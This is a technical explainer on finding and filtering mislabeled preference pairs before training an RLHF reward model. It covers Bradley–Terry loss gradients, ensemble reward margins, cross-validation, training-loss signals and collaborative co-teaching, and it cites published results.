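# Detecting and Filtering Mislabeled Preference Pairs Before Reward Model Training

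## How a wrong label enters a reward model

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of quality instead of a written definition of a good answer. Annotators, or a language model acting as a judge, compare two responses to the same prompt and label the one they judge better "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt and its two labeled responses form a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a single numerical score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly.

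Some preference labels are wrong because annotators get tired, misread their instructions or click the wrong button, or because automated judges make mistakes. The policy's only training signal is the reward model's scores, so labeling errors that distort those scores can also affect the finished system's behavior. Preference data cleaning is the attempt to find mislabeled pairs and correct or remove them before the reward model is trained. Much of the difficulty is that a label that looks wrong may record a real difference of opinion.

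### The loss and its gradient

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving every item a positive latent strength. The probability that a judge prefers one item to another is then the first item's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, e^r, turns that share into a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

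P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss on a labeled pair depends on the reward margin m, which is the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Training lowers this loss, −log σ(m), which is small when m is large and positive and grows roughly linearly as m becomes more negative. A negative margin means the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

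*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) gives the gradient of this loss as (σ(m) − 1) times the gradient of the margin m. The size of the first factor, 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), weights each pair's contribution to the update.

| Reward margin m | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

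This weighting helps when the labels are right, because training effort goes to the pairs that the model still gets wrong, but it also amplifies wrong labels. For example, a model trained on 100 pairs, 10 of them mislabeled, might learn the correct pattern well enough to put the 90 good pairs at m = +2 and the 10 bad ones at m = −2. The good pairs then have a combined weight of about 10.7 and the bad ones 8.8, so the bad pairs supply 45 percent of the total. At margins of ±3 they would outweigh the good pairs. Early in training, when all margins are near zero, they supply only about 10 percent.

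Correcting a label has a correspondingly large effect. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that swapping the two responses in a pair multiplies the pair's gradient by −e^m, where m is the model's reward for the originally preferred response minus its reward for the other. At m = −2, the swap reverses the direction of the update and shrinks it to about a seventh of its size.

The weight does not fully determine the size of the update. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient still grew with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. They were concerned that subtle pairs, such as a correct program and one with a single logical error, receive too little training signal. The same effect implies that a wrong label does more damage on a refusal paired with a compliant answer than on two nearly identical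 pieces of code.

### Mislabeled, contested and near-equal pairs

A preference pair is mislabeled when its label contradicts the choice that the annotator, or nearly all informed annotators, would make on careful reading. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response recommends dividing up the material, reviewing it daily and avoiding distractions. Ten reward models trained on this pair still gave it an average margin of −5.86, and at that margin the gradient weight is above 0.99.

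Careful annotators disagree on a contested pair because their tastes, values or readings of the prompt differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator could prefer either response without making a mistake. The paper traces most disagreement in the two datasets it covers to causes like these (discussed in a later section).

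Some pairs also contain responses that are equally good or equally bad. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for, and the average margin across the ten models is 0.0027. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish such ties from disagreement, since annotators who all see no difference agree with one another. Ties are common where the interface permits them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 percent across pairs of models, and 21.1 percent where the models are closely matched. If the interface forces a choice, the labels for these ties are random. The loss doesn't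 discount them, because a pair with a margin of zero still has a weight of one half, so training keeps pushing the model to score the two responses differently even though neither is meaningfully better.

These distinctions are often impossible to recover from the labels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced-choice labels determine only the overall balance of preference on a question. Suppose 80 of 100 labels favor response A. It could be that everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are slips, that a fifth of the annotators firmly prefer B, or that 60 annotators prefer A and the other 40 have no preference and split evenly when the interface makes them choose. These cases produce the same count but call for different treatment.

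Collecting more information from annotators would separate these causes. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement and that letting annotators abstain reveals ties. In the 80 to 20 example, two labels from different annotators conflict 32 percent of the time whatever the cause. Two labels from the same annotator also conflict 32 percent of the time if the minority labels are random slips, but never conflict if those labels come from a firm minority. Public datasets seldom contain such repeats. A reward model can use the text of the responses to draw on evidence from similar pairs, but it still learns the aggregate preference from anonymous binary labels.

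### Uniform and instance-dependent noise

To measure how many wrong labels a method catches, researchers usually create the wrong labels themselves. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tests training methods on noisy preferences, uses a typical procedure. It selects each pair independently with a fixed probability, from 0 to 30 percent, and swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Deliberately flipped labels are called injected noise, and the noise is uniform if every pair is equally likely to be flipped.

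Uniform noise is fairly benign in principle. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator would prefer response A, and ε the probability that something then flips the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the probability of observing a label for A as

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If every label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.2), a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.6 appears as 0.56. Preferences move toward 0.5 but don't cross it, so with enough data a reward model could still learn the right order, though with smaller margins.

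Under instance-dependent noise, ε varies with the prompt and the responses, so that reassurance no longer holds. For example, hurried annotators comparing two long proofs may pick the flawed one because it sounds more confident. If this flips 60 percent of the labels, a true preference of 0.95 for the correct proof appears as 0.41. Collecting more labels in the same way would only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

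Real labeling errors probably depend on the example. Long responses strain an annotator's attention, and text to which a language model assigns low probability also tends to be hard for people to follow. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from these two properties and the size of the reward margin, which reflects how easily the model tells the responses apart. Automated judges can also err systematically, for instance by favoring verbose answers that are factually wrong, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Wang and colleagues applied established methods for learning from noisy labels to preference data and judged them a poor fit, because those methods typically assume that errors do not depend on the example.

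The difference between injected flips and natural errors also affects how far to trust tests of detectors, which score pairs by how likely their labels are to be wrong. Uniform flips are as likely to affect easy pairs as hard ones, and a flipped label on an easy pair is easier to detect because it contradicts a clear pattern. Natural errors are probably concentrated where the pattern is weak, or where annotators make the same error so consistently that it becomes the pattern. A detector that finds most injected flips may therefore do considerably worse on annotators' actual mistakes.

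### Why wrong labels might lead to overoptimization

A reward model with enough capacity can fit a wrong label even when the label contradicts everything else the model has learned. Pan and colleagues, who work with labels on single responses, split the expected training loss at each input into the loss against the true label, weighted by 1 − ρ, and the loss against wrong labels, weighted by ρ, where ρ is the probability of an error at that input. Where ρ is high, the loss against wrong labels dominates the gradient, and the model memorizes those labels. *CleanRM* (2026) contains a similar result that allows different error rates for positive and negative labels.

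Training a policy against such a model risks overoptimization, the stage of training or selection at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Experimenters cannot observe true quality directly, so they measure a gold reward, the score from a stronger or held-out evaluator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later declined.

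The proposed mechanism is that wrong labels teach the reward model false features. To fit the label on the test-studying pair, a reward model has to score a brief non-answer above useful advice. It might learn this as an exception for that one prompt, which would do little harm elsewhere, or it might raise the score of short, sympathetic non-answers in general. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates a policy against a separate reward model. During PPO training, the policy generates large numbers of responses and shifts toward whatever scores well, so a small false preference that hardly affects accuracy on held-out pairs could become a regular pattern in the policy's responses.

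That is a reason to expect a connection, but the same experiments suggest it is limited. Gao and colleagues labeled their training pairs deterministically, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Their data therefore contained no wrong labels by the gold standard, yet overoptimization still appeared. They also calculated the effect of selecting for a high reward model score when that score is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. On average, gold reward then rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each extra point of score. With equal variances, that is half a point, and gold reward never falls as the score rises. For wrong labels to produce a decline, they must cause score errors that are more structured than random noise or have heavier tails than this calculation assumes.

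*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, which made it possible to compare the probability the model assigned to the human label with and without that pair in training. Memorization was strongest on easy pairs, where users had expressed a large preference, and weaker on difficult pairs, where it would have been more useful. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the reward models also learned to associate the style of particular language models with quality, and they memorized the pairs in which users had preferred the usually weaker model. Some of those pairs may be mislabeled, and others may reflect honest minority preferences. But shortcuts such as relying on a model's style, or on length and compliance, which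 Verhoeven and colleagues observed on unseen pairs, can also come from accurate labels, and removing mislabeled pairs would not correct them.

### The cleaning procedure

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods and describes the task as identifying unreliable pairs, then removing or correcting them. It models a dataset as a mixture of high-quality and low-quality examples, in which a label is either reliable or not. This model has no category for contested pairs, so a detector has to classify each one as reliable or unreliable.

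To find mislabeled pairs, developers first score every pair. They often train a preliminary reward model on the uncleaned data just to get its margins, but they can also use training losses or the verdicts of outside judges. They then choose a cutoff and flag the pairs beyond it. Yeh and Li's version of the margin method flags the 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of pairs with the smallest margins. Detection precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels are wrong.

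A sensible cutoff depends on how many labels are wrong, and published estimates vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. The share of labels it flagged ranged from 1.44 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77 percent in SHP, and was 38.97 percent in HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins of ten reward models and found that the average was below zero for about 25 percent of HH-RLHF pairs. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's labels matched the human labels on 68 percent of 155,577 Chatbot Arena pairs.

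All three figures count disagreements between a label and a model, so none directly measures error. The Cleanlab figures need particular caution because they concern single responses. A mediocre answer can win one comparison and lose another with both labels correct, and a classifier that processes one response at a time would be unlikely to predict either result reliably.

After choosing a cutoff, developers either swap the chosen and rejected labels in each flagged pair or discard the pair. They then train the final reward model on the cleaned data.

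## Scoring pairs by reward margin and by disagreement between models

The simplest way to find wrong labels uses only the preference data. A preliminary reward model scores the same pairs it was trained on, and pairs with negative margins are flagged as possibly mislabeled. But a single model's margins depend partly on chance details of training, such as which pairs it saw last. Wang and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models and compared their margins.

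### Ten models, one dataset

All ten models trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different random order each time. If d(i, m) is the margin that model m gives pair i, two numbers summarize the M = 10 margins for each pair, their mean and their standard deviation:

μ(i) = (1/M) Σ_m d(i, m)

s(i) = √[ (1/M) Σ_m (d(i, m) − μ(i))² ]

Wang and colleagues compared margins instead of raw scores, which matters because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its loss unchanged, so two models that rank every pair alike may still give the same response very different scores. The margin is unaffected because the constant cancels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed to combine scores for single responses, so they had to add a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two rewards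 toward zero.

About 25 percent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF had a negative mean reward margin. In a later version of the same work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 15 percent for OpenAI's summarization data and took the lower share as a sign of cleaner labels.

To test whether pairs with a low mean margin are more often mislabeled, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the HH-RLHF validation set. They sorted the pairs by mean margin, split them into blocks of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original annotator in each block.

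| Block of 500 validation pairs | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean margins | 0.164 |
| Mean margins near zero | 0.544 |
| Highest mean margins | 0.956 |

GPT-4 is only a substitute for careful human judges, though a fairly good one here. It agreed with human annotators 91 percent of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (93 percent).

If GPT-4 is right, about 84 percent of the labels in the lowest block are wrong, which would be excellent detection precision. But the block's 500 pairs are only the most extreme 3 percent of the validation set, which holds a tenth of roughly 170,000 comparisons. Among pairs with a mean near zero, GPT-4 agrees with the annotator slightly more often than not. Flagging every pair with a negative mean would therefore also flag many pairs whose labels GPT-4 would have kept, and precision over the quarter of pairs with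 negative means should lie somewhere between 46 and 84 percent.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50 percent accurate. The remaining six tenths all produced useful models, but the top tenth did not produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, probably because it was fitting simple surface patterns.

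They call the lowest fifth "incorrect" data, but the below-chance result is weaker evidence of labeling errors than it seems. Sorting by margin gathers the pairs whose labels run against the pattern in the full dataset, and a model trained only on those pairs will learn the opposite pattern, whatever the reason for the labels. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer cautious answers to some type of question and 20 percent prefer frank ones. The labels favoring frank answers get negative margins, and a model trained on them alone fails on a validation set where most labels favor cautious answers, even though no annotator made a mistake. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth restores ordinary accuracy (a later section covers this), but it would do so whether those labels were errors or minority preferences.

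### What the spread adds

When Wang and colleagues divided the training pairs into twenty groups by mean margin, the average standard deviation across models was flat in the middle groups and rose toward both ends. They suggest that models disagree about serious labeling errors, at the low end, because normal pairs outnumber bad ones and the models only partly learn the bad labels. At the high end, pairs with very different responses may contain simple patterns that lead models to learn features that are not robust.

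Some of the U is probably just arithmetic. Suppose one model's margins run 10 percent larger than another's. The two then differ by 0.01 on a pair with a margin of 0.1 and by 0.6 on a pair with a margin of 6. Three pairs that Wang and colleagues print fit this reading:

| Pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test ("That's a tough one" chosen) | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Outdoor running routine (two similar questions) | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
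| Request for a singer's home address (refusal chosen) | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The running routine pair has the smallest standard deviation of the three, but it is the only one where the models probably differ on which response is better. Its mean margin is 0.0027 and its standard deviation is 0.22, so some models' margins are likely positive and others negative. The mean margins of the other two pairs are about eight and nine standard deviations from zero.

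The results change if we measure the spread in probabilities, as Gleave and Irving (2022) did in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. The logistic function shrinks differences far from zero. In probabilities, the running pair has a spread of about 0.055 and the test-studying pair about 0.002.

Gleave and Irving also separate two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement among the models reflects uncertainty about the model itself, which more data could reduce. An average prediction close to one half reflects randomness in the labels, which would remain even with more data. When searching for wrong labels, a clearly negative mean margin is a third case, distinct from both. The example below uses invented margins from five models scoring three pairs.

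| Pair | Five margins | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4, −2.1, −2.7, −1.9, −2.4 | −2.3 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.1, −0.2, 0.0, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| C | −3.1, 1.6, −2.2, 2.4, −1.2 | −0.5 | 2.14 |

All five models score the rejected response in pair A well above the chosen one, so A is a good candidate for a labeling error or for a taste that few annotators share. The models score the two responses in B almost equally, which fits a tie or a pair that would split annotators evenly. C also has a negative mean margin, but two of the five models score the chosen response higher, and retraining with new random seeds could easily turn the mean positive. C is therefore a better candidate for a second human opinion than for correction.

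A rule that flags every pair with a negative mean flags both A and C, while a rule that requires the mean to be at least two standard deviations below zero flags only A. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses a similar rule based on intervals. It gives each response a range of plausible rewards and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. *RewardUQ* assumes the benchmark's labels are correct, so it treats a confident prediction against the label as the model's error. In uncleaned training data, pairs with such predictions would be suspected of being mislabeled.

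*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating the ranges, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was best in every setting. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the starting model frozen did much better when it was already tuned for reward modeling. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. A narrow spread from a large preliminary model may therefore be less reliable than it appears.

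### Filtering on the size of the margin alone

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) score pairs with one preliminary reward model. They keep the pairs with the largest absolute margin |m|, which they call the "preference difference".

Their reasoning starts from the fact that most datasets have one label per pair. If a share p of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the ideal loss weights both possible labels:

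−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

Training on a single label uses only −log σ(m). Lin and colleagues take the mean squared error between the two losses over the dataset and arrive at

MSE = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(m²).

The first factor is small when p is high on average and varies little from pair to pair, which is why they advise keeping pairs with large and consistent differences.

However, the second factor works against that advice, because keeping only large margins raises E(m²). Splitting the error into a product also requires (1 − p)² and m² to be uncorrelated, and Lin and colleagues estimate p from the margin itself, as σ(m). Without the split, the algebra is short. For a single pair the two losses differ by (1 − p)m, so the squared error is (1 − p)²m². Setting p = σ(m) gives these values:

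| Margin m | Squared error for the pair |
|---|---|
| −4 | 15.4 |
| −2 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.07 |
| +2 | 0.06 |
| +4 | 0.005 |

Large positive margins give a small error, as the paper argues. Pairs with margins near zero also contribute almost nothing, because both labels have the same loss there. Large negative margins give by far the biggest errors. The derivation excludes them by assuming that p is at least 0.5 for every chosen response, meaning that no label goes against the majority, but in practice a filter on the absolute mean margin keeps them. Of the three invented pairs above, this filter would discard B first and C second, and would keep A with its suspect label.

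The paper's own check supports this. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses in 512 HH-RLHF training pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest preference difference, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on fewer than 40 percent, and it matched the dataset's labels less than half the time. In the top fifth, it gave the same answer every time on more than half the pairs and matched 83 percent of the labels, so 17 percent of the labels in the group the filter most favors still conflicted with GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues, who kept the sign of the preference difference, found that only 4.4 percent of labels conflicted in their highest block, although that block covered a much smaller share of the data.

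Filtering still produced better policies. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the filtered HH-RLHF data, trained policies against them with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Starting model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
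| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Each subset figure is the best result from several subset sizes, which inflates it somewhat, but the random subsets had the same advantage. The evidence on the reward models themselves is weaker. Their accuracy on test pairs hardly changed. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model assigns to the labeled choice, did rise, but training only on clear-cut pairs would probably make a model more confident whether or not it was right more often.

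Performance generally fell when the filter kept less than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues think the model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) suggests another reason. The paper trained a small scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled comparisons. Accuracy depended on both the size of the margins and how well the training comparisons connected to the test responses. Filtering only by margin could cut those connections.

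### Why a model can contradict its own training labels

A reward model can disagree with a label it was trained on because every update changes parameters that all pairs share. If useful advice is labeled better than a brief non-answer in dozens of pairs and worse in one, the dozens have more influence on those parameters, so the odd pair's margin can still be negative after one pass through the data.

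In experiments with injected noise, reward models still learned the majority pattern when many labels were wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward model performance hardly changed until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar test on HH-RLHF with models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50 percent.

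The average margin shrank steadily over the same range, which makes wrong labels harder to detect. If 20 percent of labels are flipped at random, a true preference of 90 percent becomes an observed 74 percent, and the matching margin falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A correct label and a wrong one on such a pair are then about 2 points apart instead of 4.4, so the same random variation between models hides more errors. Most of this work used HH-RLHF, which seems to be a hard case. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that predictions on HH-RLHF drifted toward 50–50 sooner than on most other datasets as noise increased, and that it contained many more near-identical responses than UltraFeedback.

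Noise also changes what the margin measures. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left the labels with no information. A model trained on very noisy data therefore scores responses partly by length, and its negative margins will flag pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. This catches a real error in the test-studying pair, where the shorter answer was worse, but it also flags good labels from annotators who wanted brevity.

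Memorization also weakens the signal. Once a model has fitted a wrong label, the margin turns positive and the pair looks like any other. Wang and colleagues saw validation accuracy peak at around 4,500 steps and then drop, including on two versions of the validation set that they had checked with GPT-4. With 32 pairs per step and about 153,000 training pairs, one pass takes roughly 4,800 steps, so the decline started at about the time training began to repeat pairs. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a similar "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance on a second pass. Cohere ran the first stage of training, on about 4 million pairs, for only one pass.

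Developers who want to use margins for detection should therefore compute them by the end of the first pass through the data. The order of the pairs still matters within that pass, because training on a late pair has just moved the parameters toward its label, while the effect of an early pair has had time to fade. Shuffling the order for each model, as Wang and colleagues did, evens out this difference across the ensemble.

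### Scoring pairs with models that never trained on them

Cross-validation scores each pair with models that never trained on it, so the pair's own label can't influence those models. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset into random halves, train a model on each half, and use it to score the other. They do this three times with new splits, which produces six models and three scores for every pair.

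The models come from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. Each pair's score is its held-out loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin between the implicit rewards of its two responses.

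These scores were stable across different splits of the data. Gao, Li and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through ten runs of each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded when each model began to tell the two responses in a pair apart reliably. The order in which a model learned the pairs was much the same from run to run, and its correlation with the held-out loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for every model.

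A pair can be consistently difficult without having a wrong label. When Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the hardest 40 percent of pairs in one dataset, performance did not recover, and they concluded that such pairs mostly exceed what the model can learn. But the dataset was small and known for its quality, and 40 percent is a large share to flip, so the flipped pairs could still have included a smaller number of real errors.

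Wang and colleagues measured the margin method's precision, as agreement with GPT-4, on validation pairs that none of their ten models had trained on. Their finding that 25 percent of pairs had negative mean margins, however, comes from pairs the models had trained on. Memorization has probably raised the mean margins of some mislabeled pairs in that group above zero, so the method may catch fewer errors in a training set than the validation figures suggest.

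Held-out scoring needn't require training more models than Wang and colleagues' procedure, but developers must trade the number of scores per pair against the amount of training data per model. With ten models, a developer could train each on 90 percent of the data and score the remaining tenth, but each pair would then have only one score and no spread. Splitting the data in half five times and training a model on each half also takes ten models. This gives every pair five held-out scores, but from models trained on only half the data.

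### Errors that all the models share

Cross-validation can't expose an error that runs through the whole dataset, because both halves contain it. If hurried annotators mostly pick a flawed but confident proof over a correct one, any model that fits their labels learns to prefer the flawed proof. It then gives positive margins to mislabeled pairs and negative margins to correctly labeled ones. The spread between models may also be narrow, since they all learned from the same mistakes. A detector would flag the correct labels, and removing or flipping them would make the dataset worse.

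Gleave and Irving found early evidence that agreement among reward models only weakly predicts whether they are right. They trained a model on a full set of human comparisons, treated its predictions as the ground truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The correlation between each ensemble's spread and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

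Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion by pretraining a language model five times from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each version five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, with standard deviations below one percentage point. They disagreed more on new responses, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two models with different pretraining chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. Wang and colleagues' ten models all started from Llama-2-7B, so the spread among them probably understates how uncertain the margins are.

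Separate pretraining didn't remove the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source text. All five models rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores or subtracting the spread did little to prevent them. Lists had been equally common among chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that the models made the same error even where the labels didn't clearly favor it.

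Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an older finding that an ensemble's spread is informative near the boundary between two predictions but too small far from the training data. A trained policy's responses can be far from that data, but the preference pairs being cleaned are part of it, so the spread should be more useful for cleaning than it was in these experiments. It doesn't reveal systematic labeling errors, however, because these are well within the training data and every model fits them. Training more models on the same labels gives a more precise mean margin for those pairs, but the sign is still wrong.

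## Finding outliers by training loss

Instead of margins, a developer could flag the pairs with the highest training loss. For a single reward model at a single moment, this produces the same list. The Bradley–Terry loss L = −log σ(m) always falls as the margin m rises, so each loss corresponds to exactly one margin:

m = −log(e^L − 1).

A loss above 0.69 means the margin is negative. A loss above 2.30 means the margin is below −2.2, so the model gives the label less than a 10 percent chance of being right.

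Some detectors with other names rank pairs in the same or almost the same order as the margin m. "Self-confidence", the probability a model assigns to the recorded label, is σ(m). *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to weight each pair. With 20 to 40 percent of labels flipped, the learned weights mostly rose or fell steadily with the implicit reward margin, so they largely reproduced a ranking by margin.

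Loss adds information when a method tracks it over time or compares it between two models. Mean loss over several passes through the data can rank pairs differently from mean margin, because loss is a nonlinear function of margin. Suppose a pair has a margin of −3 after one pass and +3 after the next. Its mean margin is zero, but its mean loss is 1.55, compared with 0.69 for a pair whose margin stays at zero. Mean loss therefore ranks this unstable pair about the same as one whose margin stays at −1.3. Loss history also separates pairs that look identical at the end of training, such as an easy pair whose loss was always low and a mislabeled pair that the model memorized on the third pass.

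### The small-loss principle

Filtering by loss relies on neural networks learning consistent patterns before they memorize exceptions. Devansh Arpit and colleagues documented this in 2017 with image classifiers trained on partly random labels. If a network learns in this order, a low loss early in training is evidence that a label is correct. Trusting such examples became known as the small-loss principle.

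Several older methods use training loss or similar signals. Co-teaching, introduced by Bo Han and colleagues in 2018, trains two image classifiers side by side. Each selects the lowest-loss examples in a batch for the other to learn from. Dataset cartography, a 2020 method from Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues, tracks the probability a model gives to each text classification example's recorded label during training, then plots the examples by the mean and spread of that probability. Many of the examples with a consistently low probability were mislabeled.

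Confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab, uses held-out predictions. It flags an example as suspect if the model's probability for another class is at least as high as its average probability for that class among examples labeled with it. For preference pairs, this reduces to a cutoff on the margin. The two classes are "first response better" and "second response better", and they have the same threshold because the order of the responses is arbitrary. If a model gives recorded labels an average probability of 65 percent, a pair is suspect when the model gives the opposite label at least 65 percent, which corresponds to a margin of −0.62 or lower.

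### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted co-teaching to reward models. They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs (passes through the data) and recorded three numbers for each pair: the mean of its loss, the variance of its loss, and the share of epochs in which the model scored the chosen response higher. They used these to define three groups of pairs.

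| Group | Pairs included | Typical behavior in training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The half with the lowest mean loss | The model learns the label early and keeps it |
| Non-robust | The half with the highest mean loss | The model keeps preferring the rejected response |
| Ambiguous | The half with the highest loss variance | Loss swings widely and accuracy is near chance |

The ambiguous half overlaps the other two groups. The cutoffs also put half of the dataset in the non-robust group regardless of how many labels are wrong, so being in that group is weak evidence that a pair is mislabeled.

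Some of the printed examples are clearly mislabeled. In one non-robust pair, a new cat owner asks what they need, and the chosen response is "What do you want to know?" The rejected response at least mentions keeping the cat warm, fed and safe. In an ambiguous pair, both responses give workable accounts of making pizza, but the chosen one opens by congratulating the user on an engagement they never mentioned.

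Reward models trained only on the non-robust or ambiguous half generalized much worse than those trained on the robust half (a later section covers the policies trained against these reward models). In the dataset cartography work on text classification, ambiguous examples instead helped models generalize to new kinds of text. The results may differ because a hard classification example usually still has a right answer, while a near-tie between two responses doesn't.

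Collaborative Reward Modeling doesn't use these groups directly. It trains two reward models, r_φ and r_ψ, and filters the data as they learn. At the start of each epoch, one of the models scores the whole dataset and sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. Then, for each batch B, each model selects a fixed share λ of the pairs, taking those with the lowest loss:

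S_φ = argmin Σ_{z∈S} L(z; r_φ), over subsets S of B with |S| = λ|B|,

and likewise S_ψ for the other model. Each model then learns from the other's selection, where α is the learning rate:

φ ← φ − α ∇L(S_ψ; r_φ)

ψ ← ψ − α ∇L(S_φ; r_ψ)

Zhang, Jing and colleagues dropped 20 percent of each batch when they had flipped none or 20 percent of the labels, and 30 percent of each batch when they had flipped 40 percent. With 40 percent flipped, even a perfect filter would leave 10 wrong labels among every 70 remaining pairs, but dropping 40 percent to match the noise rate gave a worse reward model. The noise rate in real data is unknown, so they suggest estimating it by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5 percent of the pairs.

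If the data is sorted and then filtered within batches that follow the sorted order, the easiest batch, whose labels are probably nearly all correct, loses as large a share of its pairs as the hardest. The last batches, where wrong labels are concentrated, still keep 70 or 80 percent of their pairs. Since most high-loss pairs stay in the dataset, part of the benefit presumably comes from the order, which delays the worst pairs until both models have learned the main pattern. The HH-RLHF reward models trained for two epochs, and only the second could have had a very informative order, because the scoring layer is untrained when the first begins.

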